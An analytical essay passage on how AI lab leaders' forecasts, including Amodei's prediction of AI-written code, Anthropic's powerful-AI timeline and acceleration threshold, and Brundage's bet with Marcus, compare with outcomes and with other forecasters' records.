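OpenAI has also begun to describe the 2028 milestone differently. In 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger projects autonomously, and Altman spoke of a "true" one. In September 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to build one that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible, since a supervised scientist can still run a project, but a system that needs frequent help would more easily meet the second. A bet on March 2028 would need to specify how long the projects must be, how often the system must succeed without help, and who outside OpenAI will judge.

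## Anthropic's forecasts of AI-written code and of powerful AI

Altman and Pachocki called their dates goals, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been readier to say what he expects. On 10 March 2025, while discussing jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. This put his deadlines at about 10 September 2025 for 90% and March 2026 for nearly all code.

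In Amodei's forecast, "the code" could mean all new software or only Anthropic's. His sentence doesn't limit it to Anthropic, so most listeners probably took him to mean programming in general. "Writing" could cover every line an AI produces, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, or only the lines that engineers keep and merge into a company's main codebase.

### Ninety percent of which code?

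Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025, shortly before he spoke. By May 2026 the share was above 80%.

The best estimate for autumn 2025 is a rough judgement by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), he thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code committed at Anthropic and a larger share of its single-use scripts. As he understood it, the 90% forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation complicated.

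Anthropic's leaders have since put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure for merged code is conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code generated automatically by other software. Claude's share of merged code may well have passed 90% since May.

The rest of the industry was much further behind. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey found that 47% of developers used AI tools every day. If AI wrote all of those developers' code and none of anyone else's, its share would have reached 90% only if each daily user produced about ten times as much code as each other developer. Even at Google, AI generated only 50% of new code in 2026, according to Alphabet.

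| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Best figure for 2026 | Amodei's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything written at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably more than half | 90% or more, by leaders' estimate | Strong |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Probably more than half | Above 80% in May | Strong |
| All new code everywhere | Almost certainly far below 90% | About 50% at Google | Weak |

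Amodei's forecast therefore missed its deadline on the natural reading, and probably on the narrower ones too. He was much closer about the direction, since few companies in early 2025 were planning for engineers to type hardly any code.

### What a chief executive can order

Amodei could give every engineer at Anthropic unlimited use of Claude and tell them to stop writing code by hand, but that wouldn't make Claude's code good. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. He could probably have forced the share of AI-written code to 90% by September 2025, but only by accepting worse software.

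A company can also raise the share by producing more code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% came to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Some of that 20% was automatically generated, so people weren't necessarily typing more. But a company could reach 90% without its engineers writing any less, if Claude wrote nine lines for each of theirs.

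Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason appears in the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Suppose engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work. Even if coding took no time, output could only double. In that case, an eightfold rise means that Claude has sped up the other work too, or that many of the extra lines matter less.

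Amodei had much less power over other companies. He could sell them a better coding tool, but a bank or a hospital would decide for itself whether to trust it, and few would trust it within six months.

### "Will emerge" and "could emerge"

In a web post the same month about its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this view to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But Redwood Research points out that Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer.

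The advice also made a weaker forecast than the post about it. In the advice, Anthropic told the government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This wording gives an earliest date instead of an expected one, and omitting "early" before "2027" extends the period to the end of that year. If no such system has emerged by July 2027, the post will have been wrong, but the advice will still be literally true.

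Elsewhere in the same advice, though, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt read that as a probability of perhaps 80%, and "could" as perhaps 25% for early 2027. He settled on about 50% as a fair reading of Anthropic's view. The texts came from one company in one month, so the differences probably reflect careless drafting more than changes of mind. But a reader who saw only the web post would have got a much more confident forecast than the government did.

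Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such an AI could use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt turned this description into three checkable abilities. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people do it. It should be able to do the same for the remote scientific work of almost any single company. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computers to do them all at once. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously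 had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027.

He also wanted a way to tell sooner. Anthropic had published no forecasts for the months in between, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He compressed the events in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, into about 60% of the time. On the resulting timeline, AI would fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027.

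Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was the trend in METR's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the figure for real engineering inside a company would be half that.

He also argued that AI usually takes longer to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks than to beat decent ones, and that a few stubborn weaknesses can hold up full automation. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because experiments also need computing power and ideas. He thought one to four years might then pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI. A breakthrough could shorten this timeline, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came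 roughly once a decade.

### How 2026 compared with the path

Progress was faster than Greenblatt's trend predicted. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the length the trend had predicted for December. METR said that this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

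Anthropic's staff also reported larger gains than the path required. In March, 130 research employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that informal reports put the figure at about twelve times by autumn.

| Date | Greenblatt's path to powerful AI | What Anthropic or METR reported |
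|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day tasks | Staff estimate 4 times the output; time horizon about 12 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks | Claude writes over 80% of merged code |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Staff estimate about 12 times by autumn |
| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | Newest model not close to replacing research staff |

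These staff estimates deserve caution. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, vague questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below four.

AI has probably fallen behind Greenblatt's path on the length of tasks it can do. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this horizon was recently growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 82 hours by early December. Greenblatt halved the horizon for real company work, which would make it 41 hours, or about a working week. His path required AI to do tasks of many months by September.

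AI has met parts of Amodei's description sooner than most people expected. One of his examples was proving unsolved theorems, and Claude's part in Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers. On the path, that had to happen within about three more months.

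Powerful AI by early 2027 therefore still looks unlikely, though Greenblatt's 6% now seems too low. He had said he would raise it to about 15% if events followed the path until June. He also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

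Amodei told the podcaster Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of the next decade, but a forecaster could use it to excuse almost any miss when the deadline is three to six months away, or even about two years away.

### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models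 for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, scores had risen 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

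METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. He also warns that the results may not carry over to messier work that lacks clear answers.

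Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that better algorithms and more computing power both improve models. If each contributes half of the progress and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must triple to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers must work nine times as fast (3²). Good ideas also get harder to find, so she suggests a current figure of about ten times.

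Her estimate agrees with the staff's twelvefold estimate, but it is very sensitive to METR's result. The same formula gives researchers a speed-up of about 2.6 times if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times if progress is three times as fast.

Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, which is whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

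### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, defined as two years' progress at the old rate in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

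In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

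The company then changed its position in documents for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the US public, is dated 26 October. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

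It makes sense for a safety rule to rely on expectations, because benchmarks can show faster research only after that research has produced a model, and a company that waits for them will act late. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share, so outsiders can't check the forecast that met the threshold.

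This forecast also leads to action that could change the outcome. The policy calls for Anthropic to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for dangerous behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Suppose Anthropic expects progress to be 2.2 times as fast as before. If these measures slow it by 5%, it will be 2.09 times as fast and the forecast will still come true. If they slow it by 15%, it will be 1.87 times as fast, and the forecast will be self-defeating in Simon's sense.

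The smaller effect seems more likely, because none of these measures requires a pause. In the policy, Anthropic presents the more demanding steps as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If progress falls short of a doubling, the extra monitoring probably won't be the main reason.

### Sales pitch or warning

Critics suspect such forecasts are good for business. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, was warning about self-improving AI and urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but it had committed roughly $800 billion to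 computing power. An investor may therefore see the threshold as good news.

Recruitment is another plausible motive. Someone who believes powerful AI is two years away has a strong reason to join a leading laboratory now rather than spend five years on a doctorate. Nobody knows how many people have joined because of Amodei's predicted dates.

In August Anthropic published a lower estimate of its acceleration than its private figures suggested, and in November it removed much of METR's strongest evidence. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have done neither. Anthropic may have wanted to hide its methods from competitors or, in August, to avoid the duties that came with reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and makes itself sound as much like a normal company as possible, which is odd if the purpose was to warn people.

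The warning may still be sincere. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it let METR see more than it had to. Someone can believe a forecast and also profit from it, so a motive for making a forecast is weak evidence that it is false. The motive is a better reason to look closely at the wording. Anthropic wrote "will emerge" in a public post but the more cautious "could emerge" in its formal advice.

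### Liability for a forecast

Some people ridiculed Amodei for his wrong forecast about AI-written code, but the error doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic, whose value rose enormously afterwards. A misleading statement to investors can have much more serious consequences.

US law gives companies' forecasts less protection than usual when they first sell shares to the public. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material false statement or misleading omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Section 11 applies to the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, so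 a company can correct its drafts before then.

Securities law gives some protection to honest forecasts that fail. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though the opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 175 protects projections made in good faith and on a reasonable basis, including those in a first registration statement. Courts tend to reject claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings.

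Anthropic would therefore face little legal risk merely because progress failed to double. It would face more if it had said it expected a doubling while forecasting otherwise internally. If it sold $50 billion of shares and they then lost a fifth of their value, investors could claim up to $10 billion, minus any losses Anthropic could show had other causes. That maximum is 2,000 times the $5 million reputational stake in the earlier example of a laboratory leader.

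The law also gives companies a reason to warn of too much rather than too little. Investors sue companies for leaving out dangers, but rarely for disclosing dangers that never arrived. Courts have even treated a warning that something "may" happen as misleading when it had already happened. This may explain why Anthropic, which had first warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, added on 2 November that this had already happened. The same caution may have influenced its statement about the threshold, so the statement doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic thinks a doubling is nearly certain.

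Amodei's remark about code, made at a think tank in 2025, carried far less legal risk than the 2026 filing. Anthropic was a private company, and an investor suing for fraud would generally have had to prove that he knew he was misleading people or was reckless about it. He could therefore speak loosely, while lawyers had good reason to check each word of the filing.

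## How the forecasts of lab leaders, researchers and outsiders have scored

Amodei's forecast about AI-written code missed its deadline, but one miss isn't enough to tell whether lab leaders forecast better or worse than other people. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public expected much slower progress than happened. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen.

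### What each group expected

Several of his questions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
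|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030; public: 50% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | All groups averaged well below 23% for the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

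FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts but still far too low. He gives two reasons for the errors in his early forecasts. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

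The forecast of 2054, which was off by about 28 years, comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027.

Some forecasts did not underestimate the pace of change. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd may prove too optimistic about the leading laboratories' revenue, since his median forecast was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

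Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament, they underestimated AI's scores on several tests by more than other participants did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Jacob Steinhardt, the adviser who had asked Wei for a forecast, saw the same pattern in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Their habit of assuming that little will change, which often works well in geopolitics, may have hurt their forecasts of AI.

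### Remarks are harder to score than answers

LEAP's panellists all answered the same questions with numbers and dates. Company leaders mostly made remarks in speeches and interviews, so anyone scoring them has to decide which remarks count as forecasts and how to interpret them.

A different selection of forecasts gives a much worse result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what its compilers consider the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, only one of the five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so this list probably makes leaders look less accurate than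 they are. A list of remarks that people remember because they came true would make them look more accurate than they are.

A forecaster's record depends as much on the scoring rule as on which predictions are selected. The ledger's compilers count a prediction as missed whether it comes true a month late or never. Todd's rule allows up to three times the stated period. Musk made his prediction in late 2024, so under Todd's rule he would have until about the end of 2027, and the prediction would count as unresolved instead of missed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei predicting in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Tripling the three years to the end of 2027 would give him until the end of 2033.

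Todd also worked out his rule after seeing the results, and he could use only forecasts whose dates had passed. Most of those looked no more than two years ahead, the range in which a leader's inside information is most useful. The rule may not hold for longer forecasts.

People who don't run an AI laboratory have forecast about as well as those who do. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt later compressed to test Anthropic's forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, something they expected to take twelve months takes sixteen, which is well within the range that Todd allows company leaders. They underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September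 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and could no longer influence its research from inside, so running a laboratory doesn't seem necessary for forecasting this well.

### Forecasts for 2025

The enthusiasts who answered an AI Digest survey about 2025 also forecast benchmark results well. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

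| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Some respondents had an advantage on the FrontierMath question, where the forecast looks almost perfect. They answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates out the earlier respondents, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%. An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score a few weeks early could have beaten most of these earlier respondents without any special judgement.

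OpenAI may also have had some influence over the FrontierMath score, because it had commissioned the benchmark and could see all the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Forecasters suspected that laboratories would tune their models for SWE-bench Verified and might avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which could suggest that a model was dangerous.

OpenAI had complete control over the outcomes of another group of questions, which asked whether it would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

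Even these optimists underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey included an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

### The expert panel in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts were still cautious in their forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median year for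 that agreement was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' 2050 date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, though news reports can easily make it sound like the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Including that chance moves the even-odds date to roughly 2057, judging by the experts' other answers, and puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%.

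AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The record at the start of the survey was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This time superforecasters expected the fastest progress, with the record reaching eight hours by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

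None of these comparisons seems to score forecasters by employer or seniority. Murphy and colleagues came closest by comparing the predictions of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in industry, and found differences that were small and rarely statistically significant. Their panel includes important technical staff at leading AI companies, but these categories don't separate people who can redirect a laboratory's work from those who can't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking the accuracy of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, which would still put a laboratory's chief scientist in the same group as a university lecturer.

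### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the clearest evidence about one laboratory's employees, found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, all surveyed in August 2026.

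The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them could reasonably say they expected it.

On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed US adults thought it would be able to do 28% of theirs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This link was about equally strong in each group, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public.

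Staff may know more. They may also be more enthusiastic to begin with, since people who doubt that AI will amount to much seldom apply to Anthropic, and some employees presumably own shares. Influence over the outcome is a less likely explanation for most of them, because one engineer among more than a thousand can do very little about whether any company's AI makes such a discovery by 2030. Comparing senior with junior staff would help to test this, but the published results don't appear to separate them. If executives were much more confident than engineers who had seen the same test results, the executives' plans might explain part of the difference.

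### Knowledge, influence and luck

Suppose three people each gave 40 different milestones an 80% chance, and 32 of each person's milestones happened. The first judged the chances correctly. The second raised the chance of each milestone from 50% to 80% by reassigning staff and computers. The third had no influence over her milestones, which each had a 50% chance, so she was extremely lucky.

If the milestones are independent, someone in the third position would get 32 or more right only about once in 11,000 attempts. A long record can therefore rule out luck, but no matter how long it is, it can't distinguish the first person from the second, because the chances really were 80% for both.

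Luck is also harder to rule out than this suggests, because AI milestones are far from independent. Math scores, programming scores and revenue all rise when models improve quickly. Todd's comparison covers a single period of unusually fast progress, which would have made any habitual optimist look more accurate. Nardo (2026) adds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that a good record on technical questions may not carry over to politics and economics. In Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

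One useful comparison is between a leader's forecasts for her own laboratory and her forecasts for its rivals. It works best with an analyst who sees the same internal data but decides nothing. These are invented figures for how often each is right about milestones of similar difficulty:

| Forecaster | The leader's laboratory | Rival laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | 60% |
| Her analyst | 75% | 60% |
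| Outsider | 60% | 60% |

The leader is no better than the outsider at judging rivals, so general judgement doesn't explain why her forecasts are good. The analyst's extra 15 points come from inside information, and the leader's last 5 come from her position. She may have changed some outcomes, or just known her own intentions before she told the analyst.

Researchers could also compare an employee's forecasts about her laboratory from before and after she leaves. Most of her influence ends on her last day, while her inside information goes out of date over months and her general judgement stays with her. A sudden drop in accuracy would therefore point to influence, and a gradual drop to inside information. But people who leave aren't a random sample, since some leave because they have lost faith in the work. A former employee also no longer has to please investors or colleagues, so her forecasts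 may change even if her knowledge hasn't.

The third comparison is between private and public forecasts. If a leader tells her board that a milestone has a 40% chance and tells reporters 70%, the extra 30 points are probably salesmanship. She could also be honest both times if her announcement will attract enough staff and money to raise the chance, as in Simon's theory. The private forecast can also be the higher one, as when Anthropic's private estimate of its own acceleration in August 2026 was higher than its public statement suggested. Outsiders rarely see both versions, but a laboratory could give dated private forecasts to an auditor to publish after the deadline.

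### Shane Legg's even odds

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and helps to lead what is now Google DeepMind. By the end of 2011 he was writing that human-level AI would arrive around 2028, and he later gave even odds of it by that year. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his odds of minimal AGI by 2028.

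His influence grew between 2011 and 2025 as DeepMind went from a small start-up to part of one of the world's richest companies, but his date hardly moved. If the date had mainly reflected what he could make happen, it should have become earlier as he gained money and staff, unless the problem was also turning out to be harder than he had thought. The forecast therefore looks more like a belief about the whole field than a plan for one company. The belief may have led to the plan, though, since few people would found a laboratory to pursue something they thought was a century away.

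He also can't do much alone to change the total chance of the milestone being reached, because several other laboratories are working towards it. The result will be weak evidence of his skill, since it is a single event. Outsiders would learn much more if he gave separate forecasts for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Miles Brundage's bet with Gary Marcus

Miles Brundage no longer had a role at OpenAI through which to influence the outcome when he made his bet on AI progress. He had worked there for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024 to become an independent policy researcher. On 30 December 2024, he and Gary Marcus published the terms of a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

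| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow and discuss a new film; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
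| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Judges chosen by agreement have broad discretion, and can count a task that nobody has tried if it would be feasible at modest cost. The two men suggest that this means $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Completing the tasks with ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify.

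If AI can do eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these 10-to-1 odds, Brundage needs a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even, while Marcus needs only about 9%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how confident Marcus was from his accepting the bet. A note added to the terms warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

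The charity terms weaken the inference about Brundage too. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case. The winner chooses where his own money goes. If Brundage would have donated that much anyway, and thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him $1,000. The implied probability is still 91%, but if he liked both charities equally, being wrong would lose him only some of his reputation.

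He could do little to help himself win the bet. He no longer had any say in OpenAI's research, and he favours putting "brakes" on AI, so his policy work might even reduce his chances slightly. His inside information was about two months old when he made the bet and will be more than three years old at the deadline. The bet therefore looks like good evidence of his general view of AI progress. It would properly test whether leaving OpenAI changed that view only if he had given odds on the same ten tasks while he worked there. He had already expressed similar confidence in public, so it probably didn't change much.

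The bet was still open in early December 2026, with almost thirteen months left. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, AI would need about an 89% chance of completing each one for Brundage to have a 91% chance that it completes at least eight. They aren't independent, because one much better model could help with all of them. The mathematical task is strict, because the AI must convert existing proofs from 20 papers without failing once.

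The book and screenplay tasks may be harder for Brundage to win. If the judges reject both, he will need all eight of the other tasks, including the bug-free code and the scientific discoveries. The terms don't define "Pulitzer-caliber", so much depends on the judges' taste.
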